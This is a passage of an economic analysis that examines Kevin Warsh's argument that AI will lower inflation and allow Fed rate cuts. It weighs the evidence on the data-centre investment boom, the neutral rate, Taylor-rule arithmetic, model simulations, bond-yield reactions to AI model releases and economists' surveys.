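The Fed gains room to cut rates when AI would otherwise push inflation below 2 percent. If inflation starts at 2 percent and AI lowers it by one percentage point, the Fed can encourage more spending until inflation is back on target. If inflation starts at 3.7 percent, the same reduction leaves it at 2.7 percent, still above target. In *Warsh, AI and Lower Policy Rate?*, written before Warsh took office, Continuum Economics expected two quarter-point cuts in 2026. It thought further cuts would require the FOMC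 to see a risk of inflation falling below target, or to lower its estimate of the neutral rate.

Spending was growing much too fast for AI alone to bring inflation down to 2 percent. The September figures show that business output grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the second quarter and its price rose by 4.7 percent, so spending on that output grew by about 7 percent. With spending growing at that pace, 2 percent inflation would have required output to grow by more than 5 percent. AI would have had to add nearly 3 percentage points to output growth, about twice the Goldman Sachs forecast that Kedia cites.

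Hetzel, a monetary economist sympathetic to firm rules for the Fed, thinks the Fed should keep total spending growing in line with potential output. If an AI boom threatened to push spending above that path, the Fed would have to raise rates even while inflation was still low. He calls the assumption that an AI shock should lead to lower rates "unwarranted".

A central bank could also let AI lower prices without offsetting the fall. Kedia takes this idea seriously, but as a reason to reconsider the 2 percent target in the long run, not to cut rates soon. John Cochrane, in an essay for the Cato Institute, asks whether falling prices would be a problem if wages held steady. A family whose pay stays flat while prices fall by 1 percent gains about as much buying power as one whose pay rises by 3 percent while prices rise by 2 percent. But if both families have fixed mortgage payments, only the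 second family's payment shrinks each year as a share of its pay.

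## What the AI investment boom does to prices

The main objection to Warsh's second premise is about timing. Building data centres adds to demand well before it adds to supply, so it pushes prices up first. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November 2026 that the buildout was currently "exerting upward pressure on demand and inflation" and that productivity gains might lower prices only "in the future", without giving a date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Economists in a World Economic Forum survey expected notable gains in most sectors to take another two years, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*.

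### Why people spend before the gains arrive

Jefferson (2026) explained in July, in *Navigating economic shocks*, that optimism about AI can raise both investment and consumption before productivity improves. Firms have to invest early because capacity takes years to build. A company that hopes to rent out computing power in 2028 has to order the building, the chips and the power connection well before then. If it waits for proof of demand, a competitor may win the customers.

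Households may spend early because they prefer a steady standard of living. Suppose a worker who earns and spends $50,000 a year comes to believe that AI will raise her pay to $60,000 next year. If we ignore interest, she can borrow $5,000 now and spend $55,000 in both years. Her spending rises 10 percent this year, although she produces no more. If many people do this, shops face extra demand with no more goods to sell.

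Few households can borrow that freely against raises they may never get, and people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more instead. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), sent to Congress in July, found that capital investment rose considerably in the first quarter while household consumption rose "only very modestly". In that quarter, firms seem to have done most of the spending in anticipation of gains from AI.

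Rising share prices let some households spend more now. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said in October 2025 that a stock market driven by a few AI firms had lifted spending by high earners, according to TipRanks. The top 20 percent of households by income own more than 85 percent of corporate equity. If shareholders spend 3 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, a $1 trillion gain in share prices adds $30 billion to demand, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. Gains of several trillion dollars would have a significant effect on demand, but a fall in share prices would reduce it.

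### How large the boom is

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest investors in AI data centres, together had capital spending of $200 billion in 2024. Projections cited by the Minneapolis Fed show that figure approaching $1 trillion by 2027, which would be nearly a fifth of the roughly $5.5 trillion of all private investment in the United States. The Associated Press' *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (2026) puts data-centre investment in 2026 at probably more than $700 billion.

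This spending's contribution to growth depends on how much it increases each year. A rise of $800 billion over three years averages about $267 billion a year, or nearly 0.9 percent of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. But some of the money goes to sites abroad, and much of it buys imported chips and servers, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. If foreign sites and imports took half the total, the boom would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, close to the "few tenths of 1%" that Warsh guessed at his April hearing.

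The Minneapolis Fed concludes that AI is "moderately heating up today's economy". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, quotes a stronger description of AI as "the number one source of growth for the U.S. economy". Both can be true, because in an economy growing by about 2 percent a year, a contribution of 0.4 points is modest but could be the largest from any one source.

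Imports reduce the boom's contribution to American GDP much more than they reduce its effect on American prices. Memory chips trade on a world market, so an American laptop maker has to outbid AI companies for them wherever the chips are made.

Much of the spending is still to come. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) said that by May companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans but had carried out only a small part of them. She expected that firms might later invest heavily in robotics too.

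### How the spending reaches consumers

The AI investment boom raises prices most clearly through memory chips. AI systems need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. Making more of it leaves fewer wafers for ordinary memory. New chip factories take years to build, and in the meantime buyers compete for a nearly fixed supply. Prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7 percent in a year, according to *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026). Apple raised the prices of many laptops and iPads by hundreds of dollars, and Microsoft announced increases of $100 to $150 for its Xbox consoles from 1 August, according to Webull's *Fed Flags a Fresh Inflation Threat That Could Rattle Markets*.

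Software also became more expensive, although one might expect AI to make it cheaper. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports that consumer prices for computer software and accessories were a record 17 percent higher in June than a year earlier. An increase of that size in a category that makes up 1 percent of household spending adds 0.17 percentage points to inflation, so a few such increases are enough to noticeably raise the national rate.

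Data centres also need transformers, switches and cabling. Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, described a manufacturer in her district that makes electric switching for data centres. Quartz (2026) reported that the firm told her its customers "will pay almost any price" and needed things "built yesterday". A buyer in that position outbids others who need the same equipment, such as a hospital or a housing developer.

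The evidence on electricity is weaker. Cook said that electricity and water prices had each risen about 5 percent over the past year. But she estimated overall PCE inflation at 3.8 percent in the year to April, so electricity rose only slightly faster than prices overall. For a household that spends 2 percent of its budget on power, a 5 percent increase raises its cost of living by 0.1 percent, and data centres can explain only part of that.

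The boom has raised labour costs for builders by pushing up pay in a few occupations, but it has not sped up wage growth in general. Cook reported a notable pickup in pay for specialist construction trades, which include electricians. Overall, average hourly earnings were 3.1 percent higher in October than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Says Core PCE Inflation Could Ease Toward 2% Next Year* (2026).

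### How much of the 2026 inflation comes from AI

Inflation began rising because of tariffs and then energy prices, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026). In March, Powell said data-centre construction was adding to inflation in the short term (Roytburg, 2026). By July, the Fed listed the AI buildout alongside tariffs and energy in its report to Congress (Reuters, *Fed report cites 'stepped-up' inflation due to tariffs, Iran war, AI buildout*, 2026).

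In November, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, roughly estimated why core PCE inflation exceeded 2 percent in the year to September. She attributed about a quarter of the excess each to AI, tariffs and energy, and much of the rest to the lingering effects of earlier shocks. Core inflation excludes energy prices, but energy still affects it because firms pass on their fuel costs in other prices, such as air fares. The breakdown is Bowman's own estimate, not a statistic the Fed publishes, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Now Drives About a Quarter of America’s Excess*.

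Bowman thought core inflation was about 3.3 percent in October. If it was similar in September, it exceeded the target by about 1.3 percentage points, of which AI accounted for about 0.3. Without AI, core inflation would still have been around 3 percent, well above the 2 percent target. The exact shares are uncertain because the causes overlap. For example, a tariff and a memory shortage can both raise the price of the same laptop.

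In June, Daly disagreed that AI was behind the rise in inflation. She blamed tariffs and, more recently, energy and food, according to Reuters' *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation* (2026). She thought AI could push prices down over five to ten years, but called this "not a pressing issue" for a central bank working on a 12-month horizon. She and Bowman may disagree partly because they use different measures. PCE inflation including food and energy was about 1.7 percentage points above target in June. An AI contribution of 0.3 points would be less than a fifth of that, and easy to overlook when petrol prices jump.

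Consumer inflation was mild in June and July while AI investment continued, but Axios (2026) warned in August that renewed fighting in the Middle East had since raised energy costs. Energy therefore seems to explain the month-to-month swings better than AI does. AI's effect is clearer in the prices of goods other than food and energy. Cook's *Economic Outlook* (2026) reports that these prices, which had been falling before the pandemic, rose at an annual rate of 5 percent in the first half of 2026. Cook thought most of the tariff effect was over by then and pointed to AI spending as a new shock. By November, Chicago Fed president Goolsbee was also naming data-centre construction as a cause of high inflation (CBS News, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*, 2026).

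An effect of 0.3 points is too small to make AI the main cause of high inflation. But Warsh's argument depends on AI lowering inflation, and in 2026 AI was raising it.

### Warsh's reply on 15 July 2026

Warsh conceded much of this in testimony to a Senate panel on 15 July. He said that AI investment was bidding up the price of chips and suspected that it would raise "measured prices" over the next 12 months. "Whether that's inflationary or not, that's up to the Federal Reserve," he said, according to Axios' *Warsh*. He expected supply to respond, so he did not view "a one-time change in prices as necessarily being inflationary". When Jack Reed asked about colleagues who were more worried, Warsh called the disagreement "one of the good family fights".

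He had drawn the same distinction between a one-time price change and continuing inflation in May 2025. Suppose inflation would otherwise be 2 percent and AI investment adds a percentage point in the first year:

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total rise in prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6.1% |
| Prices jump once | 3% | 2% | 2% | 7.2% |
| Prices jump, then new supply brings them back | 3% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% |
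| Prices jump again every year | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9.3% |

Warsh's answer does not distinguish between the second and third cases. Prices can jump just once even if supply never responds, but families then face permanently higher prices. If supply responds, some of the increase reverses. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, made a similar forecast on the same day, saying that AI-related shortages should ease as supply increases, according to Quartz (2026). Levin notes that Micron and SK hynix, two of the largest memory makers, have new factories due in 2027 and 2028. Relief from those factories would come mostly after the 12 months Warsh discussed.

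The fourth case is the dangerous one, and Warsh's distinction does not rule it out. If AI spending stayed at a high level, chips would stay expensive, but their prices would not keep rising. AI can add to inflation every year only if demand keeps growing faster than supply. Spending is projected to rise towards $1 trillion by 2027, so this is possible for at least another year.

### When a central bank can ignore a price rise

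Jefferson says that, as a general rule, a central bank may be right not to respond to a shock that is likely to reverse before a change in interest rates could take effect. Raising rates in response to a brief shortage would reduce demand after the shortage had ended.

The case for raising interest rates also depends on whether the shock began with supply or demand. When a war cuts the supply of oil, prices rise and the economy weakens. Higher rates would help reduce inflation but eliminate more jobs, so the Fed has a reason to wait. Extra demand raises both prices and employment. The Fed can then raise rates to reduce inflation without the same conflict, as long as employment is already about as high as the economy can sustain. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, near the level that most economists considered sustainable.

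AI investment is so far mainly a demand shock, so the usual case for waiting out the price rises is weaker than it is for an oil shock. Williams said in early July that AI demand was the cause of inflation he was watching most closely. According to Fortune (2026), he said that if this demand turned out to be sustained, "that's the kind of situation where you don't look through this".

One argument for leaving rates alone anyway is that raising them may do little to slow AI spending. Ehsan reports Bowman's view that monetary policy has limited influence on the prices of memory chips, semiconductors and computers, all of which had risen by double-digit percentages. If the largest technology companies build regardless of rates, increases will restrain house builders and small firms instead. Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) raised the same concern. Hammack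 drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, saying the Fed might need higher rates if inflation persisted and existing rates were restraining nobody.

Hammack's conclusion follows if the Fed's aim is to control total spending. The Fed can offset a boom in data centres by discouraging other purchases, although this burdens people who did not cause the problem. AI companies are also more sensitive to interest rates than her example of the switching manufacturer suggested. Smaller data-centre developers rely on debt, and Levin reports that borrowing costs surged in October for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Warsh said that month that the September rate increase was making technology investors more selective.

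As Powell had feared in March, a series of shocks can also cause persistent inflation, even if each would have faded alone. Cook warned that firms may base prices and wages on past inflation, whatever its source. A café owner who has paid more for supplies every year may raise menu prices again next year without asking whether the last increase came from a tariff or a chip shortage. Her staff may ask for a raise for the same reason. These decisions then keep inflation going after the original shocks have passed.

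In July, Cook saw little sign that this had begun. Most measures of wage growth were still slowing, and people's longer-term inflation expectations were mostly steady, which supports Warsh. Core inflation is less encouraging for him because it showed no improvement over six months. Cook estimated it at 3.3 percent in the year to April, and Bowman's estimate for October was the same. But this doesn't refute him, because a one-time price rise stays in the yearly inflation rate for 12 months. A fairer test would be whether AI-related prices are still rising quickly in the second half of 2027.

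Even if Warsh is right that the rise in prices is temporary, that is a reason not to raise rates but doesn't justify cutting them.

### Levin's criticism

Jonathan Levin, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in October that Warsh's view of AI is "fundamentally a long-run bet", but that AI is "clearly adding to inflation at the moment". He cites Paulson, who said that AI was clearly affecting prices, though its impact on productivity was still unclear.

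Warsh could accept most of this description. He told Sadi Khan in December that the gains would probably take a while to spread, and in July he expected higher prices first. Other Fed officials expect much the same sequence. Cook said in September that AI would keep pushing prices up in the near term and that productivity gains would bring modest disinflation within a few years, according to *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026). The dispute is over how much weight to give those later years when setting interest rates now.

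Warsh has also been less willing than his colleagues to discuss the boom's near-term effect on prices. On 16 November he opened a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco with a speech that covered job losses and the danger of a stock-market fall. The Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reported that he did not mention inflation, though many of his colleagues blamed data centres for speeding it up.

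Levin was particularly worried that Warsh would overreact if the boom stalled and abandon further rate increases. An index of AI shares had fallen by as much as 10 percent in October. Levin thought a moderate slowdown would help with inflation, because chip makers could use more of their wafers for ordinary memory again. He supported the Fed's decision to pause in October but wanted a quarter-point increase in December.

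A severe slowdown might give the Fed good reason to cut rates, because demand would have collapsed. Bowman said that AI-related debt was on track to exceed $800 billion in 2026, and that disappointing revenues could bring a sharp fall in AI share prices and tighter credit. The Fed would then be cutting because AI had earned less than investors hoped, not because it was succeeding, as Warsh had expected.

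## Third premise: lower inflation allows lower rates

Even if AI eventually lowers inflation, the Fed may not be able to cut interest rates. Borrowers care about inflation-adjusted rates, so Warsh's third premise depends on how AI affects the neutral rate, or r*, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Many economists expect a productivity boom to raise the neutral rate.

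If AI lowers inflation and r* does not move, the Fed has to cut rates to keep credit from getting tighter. But if AI lowers inflation by 0.8 points and raises r* by the same amount, credit is no tighter than before at an unchanged policy rate, and a cut would stimulate the economy.

### Why a productivity boom could raise the neutral rate

The neutral rate balances saving and investment in an economy running at its potential. A productivity boom affects both.

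Suppose a warehouse owner can borrow at 5 percent. She won't buy a sorting machine that would earn 4 percent a year. If better AI software raises the machine's return to 7 percent, she will borrow to buy it, and so will other firms whose projects have become profitable. Households that expect higher pay will also see less need to save. With more borrowing and less saving, the interest rate has to rise to keep total spending within what the economy can produce.

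In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) gave both reasons for expecting AI to put upward pressure on rates. He had already raised his long-term estimate of r* "modestly" in 2025 because of higher productivity. In *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, Jefferson (2026) said the same month that persistent gains in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily". He also thought strong productivity growth might help bring inflation back to target. Jefferson therefore partly agreed with Warsh about inflation, but his view of the neutral rate counts against the rate cuts that Warsh thought lower inflation would allow.

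### The standard formula

Textbook models reduce the household side of this to one line:

r* ≈ impatience + (expected growth ÷ willingness to shift spending over time)

Impatience is the interest rate that would keep people from spending their savings now if they expected no growth. Expected growth means growth in consumption per person. Willingness to shift spending is a number economists estimate from behaviour. A value of 1 means that when interest rates rise by one percentage point, people shift their spending so that it grows one percentage point faster each year.

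If impatience is 0.5 percent and willingness to shift spending over time is 1, expected growth of 1.5 percent a year gives an r* of 2 percent. If AI raises expected growth to 2.5 percent, r* rises to 3 percent. People who expect to be richer later want to spend some of that money now, so it takes a higher interest rate to get them to wait.

How much r* rises depends heavily on the willingness to shift spending. The same improvement in growth would raise r* by two points if that willingness has a value of 0.5, but by only half a point if the value is 2.

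*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) briefly reviews the historical evidence for the formula, which is mixed. A recent cross-country study by Chow and colleagues found that medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. PIMCO, an asset manager, says in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that the existing evidence offers little support for the popular view. The formula therefore gives good reason to doubt that r* will stay the same, but it can't reliably predict how far r* will move.

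### The Taylor rule

To combine the effects of AI on inflation, output and r*, economists often use a rule that John Taylor proposed in 1993:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Inflation appears twice in the rule, so when inflation falls by one point, the prescribed policy rate falls by 1.5 points. Taylor treated r* as a constant, but here it can change.

The rule gives a useful starting point for April 2026. The median FOMC projection for the policy rate in the long run was 3.1 percent, which implies an r* of 1.1 percent after subtracting the 2 percent inflation target. With core PCE inflation at 3.0 percent and an output gap of zero, the rule gives:

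1.1 + 3.0 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.6 percent

The rate the rule prescribes was about a percentage point above the policy rate at the time. The Fed doesn't follow the rule mechanically, but anyone who did would recommend a cut only if AI lowered the prescribed rate by more than that. Trump's preferred rate of 1 percent is much further below the prescribed rate. Even with inflation at target and no output gap, the rule would prescribe 1 percent only if r* were minus 1 percent.

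The table below shows how AI could change the prescribed rate, in percentage points. In the first three cases, AI lowers inflation by half a point and the output gap by one point. In the last case, an AI investment boom comes before the productivity gains. It adds 0.3 points to inflation, as Bowman estimated for 2026, and 0.3 points to the output gap, in line with Warsh's "few tenths". The r* figures are illustrative.

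| Case | Through inflation | Through output gap | Through r* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r* does not change | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.25 |
| r* rises by 1 point | −0.75 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.25 |
| r* rises by 1.5 points | −0.75 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| Boom before the gains arrive | +0.45 | +0.15 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

Warsh's argument works well in the first case. In the second, the Fed could cut rates by only a quarter of a point, and in the third it should raise them, even though AI is lowering inflation by just as much. Because r* depends on the growth people expect, it can also rise years before AI lowers any prices.

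### Surprise gains and expected gains

In *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy*, four Chicago Fed economists (Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested how much expectations matter. They built a simple model economy in which wages and prices adjust slowly and the central bank follows a Taylor rule that tracks r*. They raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year for ten years and ran the model twice.

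In the first run, the gains surprise people every year because they keep expecting growth to return to normal. Expected growth doesn't change, so neither does r*. Inflation falls, and the policy rate under the rule is about 0.75 points lower. The second run has the same technology, though this time everyone knows from the start that the gains are coming. Inflation falls about as much, but people try to spend their future income early, so r* rises and the policy rate goes up by about 0.5 points.

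Output also rises above potential in both runs, because wages lag behind productivity and firms expand production to take advantage. The output gap therefore raises the prescribed rate, whereas the table favored Warsh's argument by having the gap lower it.

Barlevy and colleagues also modeled a central bank that ignores the change in r* and reacts only once inflation and overheating appear. Inflation rises much higher, and the bank eventually raises rates more than if it had moved at the start. Warsh also warns against waiting for the data, but in this model waiting delays rate increases rather than cuts.

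Fed governor Christopher Waller had doubts about the simulations when Goolsbee presented them at a Hoover Institution conference in May. He thought people do not in practice spend much more when they expect to be richer, because some are slow to change their habits and others have no savings and cannot borrow against future pay. The economists added both features to the model. Even with about a third of households living pay cheque to pay cheque, the effect ran in the same direction, because the remaining households still determine the interest rate. This answers Waller on the effect's direction more than on its size.

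The second run looks more like 2026. Companies are building data centres for customers they do not yet have. Barlevy and colleagues cite a survey in which the typical economist, technology worker and member of the public all expected AI to boost productivity growth significantly over the next decade. Dawn's *'Rising productivity could fuel inflation'* (2026) quotes Goolsbee as saying in May, "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise to prevent overheating." Warsh therefore weakens his own case for a cut as he convinces more people that a boom is coming.

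*Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), a speech by the New York Fed president, offers Warsh better support. Williams argues that people usually take years to recognise a change in the trend of productivity growth, because yearly growth has swung between minus 2 and 7 percent around an average of just over 2. Forecasters were slow to notice the slowdown of the 1970s and the acceleration of the 1990s. In his simulations, slow recognition delays the rise in real interest rates and makes the fall in inflation larger and longer, so for a few years the economy behaves much as Warsh describes.

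Two details of the speech are less favourable to Warsh's argument. Real interest rates rise earlier when firms have to buy new equipment to get the productivity gains, as they do with AI. And if people recognise the change immediately, inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point in Williams's model, whereas in the Chicago model it falls about as much as when the gains are a surprise. Real rates rise in both models.

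### Reasons the neutral rate might not rise

The neutral rate could stay flat or fall if the gains go mainly to people who save a lot. Suppose AI adds $100 billion to incomes. Saving rises by $10 billion if the money goes to households that save 10 cents of each extra dollar, but by $50 billion if it goes to rich shareholders who save 50 cents. With more savings to lend, lenders have to accept lower interest rates to find enough borrowers. In *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, Cook (2026) said AI could eventually lower the neutral rate by increasing inequality, among other ways. She thought AI investment might have pushed the rate above its pre-pandemic level, but that this could reverse once the productivity gains had fully arrived.

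Fear has a similar effect. A programmer who thinks AI may take her job in two years has good reason to save more now, even if she expects the country as a whole to grow richer. The formula leaves this out because it assumes people are confident about their future income.

Warsh's third premise could still hold if AI lowers r* because workers are frightened or because shareholders collect the gains. Either outcome would hurt him politically, though, because he promised a boom with large increases in take-home pay.

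AI might also make capital goods cheaper. If a company can get the computing power it needs for $5 billion instead of $10 billion, it needs to borrow less, unless the lower price leads it to buy twice as much. Falling computer prices could reduce borrowing in this way over the long run, but in 2026 the AI boom was making chips and computers more expensive.

Finally, the gain may not last. If productivity jumps by 3 percent and then grows at its old pace, people will be richer but have no reason to expect faster growth, so r* returns to where it was. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), St. Louis Fed president Musalem said that a temporary gain mostly lowers costs and might allow lower rates, while a persistent one also raises demand and usually requires the central bank to raise its policy rate. In early 2026, his staff estimated a 25 percent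 probability that the economy was in a period of lasting high productivity growth.

A temporary gain is therefore better for Warsh's third premise than a lasting one. But the gains must last for AI to be "structurally disinflationary", and r* will stay where it is only if people don't expect them to last. Both conditions can hold for a while, as in Williams's simulations, but probably not for a decade.

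Other forces may also hide the effect of AI on r*. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that data-centre investment was pushing rates up, but weaker housing investment was offsetting this for the time being. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI and longer lives together. In the model, an AI productivity shock raises the real interest rate slightly, but the effect fades as firms accumulate AI capital, and longer lives push the rate down.

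### What bond markets have done

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors believed the standard formula and expected AI to speed up growth, long-term yields should instead have risen when AI improved faster than expected. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

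They used Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, to separate good news from bad. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if it led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Only these releases came with a statistically significant fall in yields. The pattern held when they dropped any three releases or controlled for other economic news, although 30 events is a small sample.

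On the face of it, this evidence favours Warsh. But its meaning depends on why yields fell, and there are at least four explanations:

- Investors expected slower growth in consumption. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.
- They thought extreme outcomes less likely. Both human extinction and unlimited abundance would make saving pointless, so if investors worry less about either, they save more and yields fall.
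- They expected the gains to go to wealthy shareholders, who would put more of their money into safe bonds.
- They expected faster growth to improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer.

The first explanation would lower r*, but only because investors disagreed with Warsh about growth. The third would help him most, since r* could then fall even in a boom. In a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners control, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This may offer some support for the third explanation, because closed models plausibly concentrate the profits in fewer hands, though the two kinds of release may also differ in other ways.

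In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue for the fourth explanation. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises almost automatically, but much of government spending does not. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. Around the time of 17 AI releases, the 10-year yield fell by only 0.09 points over fifteen days. To explain that fall, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by little more than 0.01 points. The argument assumes that Congress would not use the extra revenue to cut taxes, which it did in the early 2000s.

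In their calculation, real interest rates rise with growth, by about the same amount in the long run. Investors accept a lower yield because the government looks like a safer borrower, not because the neutral rate (r*) has fallen. Treasury yields could therefore fall after an AI release even if the neutral rate has risen, and the Fed could be wrong to treat that fall as a reason to cut rates.

The releases also explain little of where interest rates ended up. Thirty lasting declines of a tenth of a percentage point would add up to about three points. The 10-year Treasury yield did not fall by anything close to that, even allowing for overlapping effects from releases that came close together. Either the declines faded or other forces offset them.

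### How high Fed officials put the neutral rate

In March 2026, Philadelphia Fed president Paulson translated three productivity forecasts into plausible values for the policy rate once inflation is at 2 percent and the economy is in balance (Paulson 2026, *Monetary Policy and Productivity*). Subtracting 2 percent for inflation from these values gives r*.

| Scenario | Long-run productivity growth | Long-run policy rate | r* |
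|---|---|---|---|
| Gains since the pandemic fade | 1 to 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| AI brings a surge of three to five years | about 2.25% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| AI lifts growth for good | noticeably above 2.25% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The policy rate was 3.50 to 3.75 percent at the time. On Paulson's figures, it would end up roughly there in the long run if AI transforms the economy as Warsh expects, but could eventually fall by a full point if AI disappoints.

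Paulson took these rates from the committee's projections, not from a model, so they show what officials consider plausible. They also imply a weaker link between productivity growth and r* than the formula does with a willingness of 1. From the first scenario to the second, productivity growth rises by about a point and r* rises by 0.6 points. Paulson did not claim to know which scenario was most likely, though her own estimate was close to the middle one.

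Several of her colleagues expressed similar views. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said in February that AI investment might be driving up the neutral rate, according to a table of officials' remarks by Yardeni Research (2026), a market research firm. Hammack had said in December that the rate could be "more upward biased" if AI was having a larger effect on productivity, CNN (2026) reported. Even Stephen Miran, who kept voting for cuts, had argued that higher productivity could raise the neutral rate, according to Continuum Economics. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Krugman nevertheless counts Miran, Bessent and Warsh among those who used the coming AI boom to argue for looser policy.

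Continuum Economics suggests that Warsh could try to win these colleagues over by arguing that AI has raised potential output, that actual output has not caught up, and that the Fed should cut rates to close the gap. The argument is sound if the gap exists, but in April Warsh told the Senate that the economy was close to full employment.

Officials also disagreed about whether the policy rate was already low. In March Powell put it at the high end of neutral or slightly above. In May, with the rate unchanged, Musalem said that the real policy rate was below the committee's estimate of long-run neutral. They seem to have adjusted for inflation differently. The policy rate of 3.6 percent was above the long-run neutral estimate of 3.1 percent, which assumes 2 percent inflation. But subtracting March's PCE inflation of 3.5 percent leaves a real policy rate of 0.1 percent, well below the estimated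 real neutral rate of 1.1 percent. Powell's comparison is better if the public expects inflation to fall back to 2 percent soon; otherwise Musalem's is.

None of these officials can observe r*, but Hetzel suggests a way to set rates without knowing it. The economy is probably straining its capacity if suppliers take longer to deliver, inventories shrink and new orders pile up. In that case, the policy rate is below r* and should rise. This approach would be useful in an AI boom because these signs can appear while inflation is still low, and the Fed would not first need to decide how much of the growth comes from AI.

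### The *Financial Times* survey

The *Financial Times* report that Van Hollen cited at the hearing was based on a snap poll the newspaper ran with the University of Chicago's Clark Center. The Clark Center published the results in *FTxBooth* (2026) on 9 February, ten days after Trump announced Warsh's nomination. The 45 respondents were academic macroeconomists, nearly all at American universities. They included Jason Furman and Karen Dynan of Harvard, James Hamilton of the University of California, San Diego, and Jonathan Wright of Johns Hopkins, a former Fed economist.

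The Clark Center (2026) questionnaire included two questions about AI, both of which had a two-year horizon. The first was about "the likely effects of the AI boom on PCE inflation". The second was about the boom's "likely overall effects" on the neutral real interest rate, and 44 of the 45 respondents answered it.

GlobeSt gives the answers on inflation:

| Expected effect of AI on PCE inflation | Share of respondents |
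|---|---|
| Lower by more than 0.2 points | 13% |
| 0.2 points or less | 58% |
| Higher by up to 0.5 points | 24% |
| Higher by 0.5 points or more | 4% |

Asia Business Daily's *'Kevin Warsh Is Wrong'* reports that 56 percent of respondents expected little effect on the neutral rate (r*) and 32 percent expected a slight rise. At most 12 percent could have expected the clear fall in r* that would most help Warsh's argument.

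The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* quotes the *Financial Times* as writing that almost 60 percent of respondents expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 points. Judging by the other options, the middle answer on inflation probably covered small increases as well as small decreases. If so, most respondents expected almost no effect on inflation in either direction, and were not endorsing a weak version of Warsh's forecast.

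The newspaper began its report by saying that top academics had "dismissed" Warsh's claim that AI would make room for rate cuts. The newspaper inferred this, since none of the poll's questions about AI were about rate cuts. The inference is fair for the next two years, because twice as many respondents expected AI to raise inflation noticeably as expected it to lower it, and few can have expected a lower neutral rate. But an economist could expect almost no effect by early 2028 and a large one by 2035, so the poll is stronger evidence against Warsh's timing than against his view of the technology. Van Hollen used the poll to argue against a deep cut by the end of 2026, which is well within the two years it covered.

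So far, judging by Bowman's estimate, the minority who expected a modest rise in inflation have been closest.

### Yardeni Research's case against cuts

In April, shortly before the hearing, Ed Yardeni and a colleague at Yardeni Research argued that Warsh's case was "fundamentally flawed", according to MacroMicro's summary of their note. They agreed with him that a productivity boom was under way, but thought a real boom would raise the neutral rate and leave little room to cut.

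By their account, Warsh relied on the idea that r* falls when labour's share of income falls, because owners of capital save more of their income than workers do. This is the inequality argument again, although Warsh's best-known statements rest on lower inflation instead. Yardeni and his colleague thought that three forces had broken the link in the 2020s:

- Retired baby boomers, who hold $89.6 trillion of wealth, are spending more than they earn, which reduces national saving.
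- Tighter immigration policy keeps out people of working age, who tend to save more than average.
- Firms throughout the economy want capital for AI and automation, and they bid up its price.

The first two arguments are weaker. Baby boomers will not spend all of their wealth, and people who expect to live longer save more before they retire. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, longer lives lower the interest rate for this reason. Lower immigration could move r* either way, because it reduces investment as well as saving. A country with fewer new workers needs fewer new homes, offices and machines.

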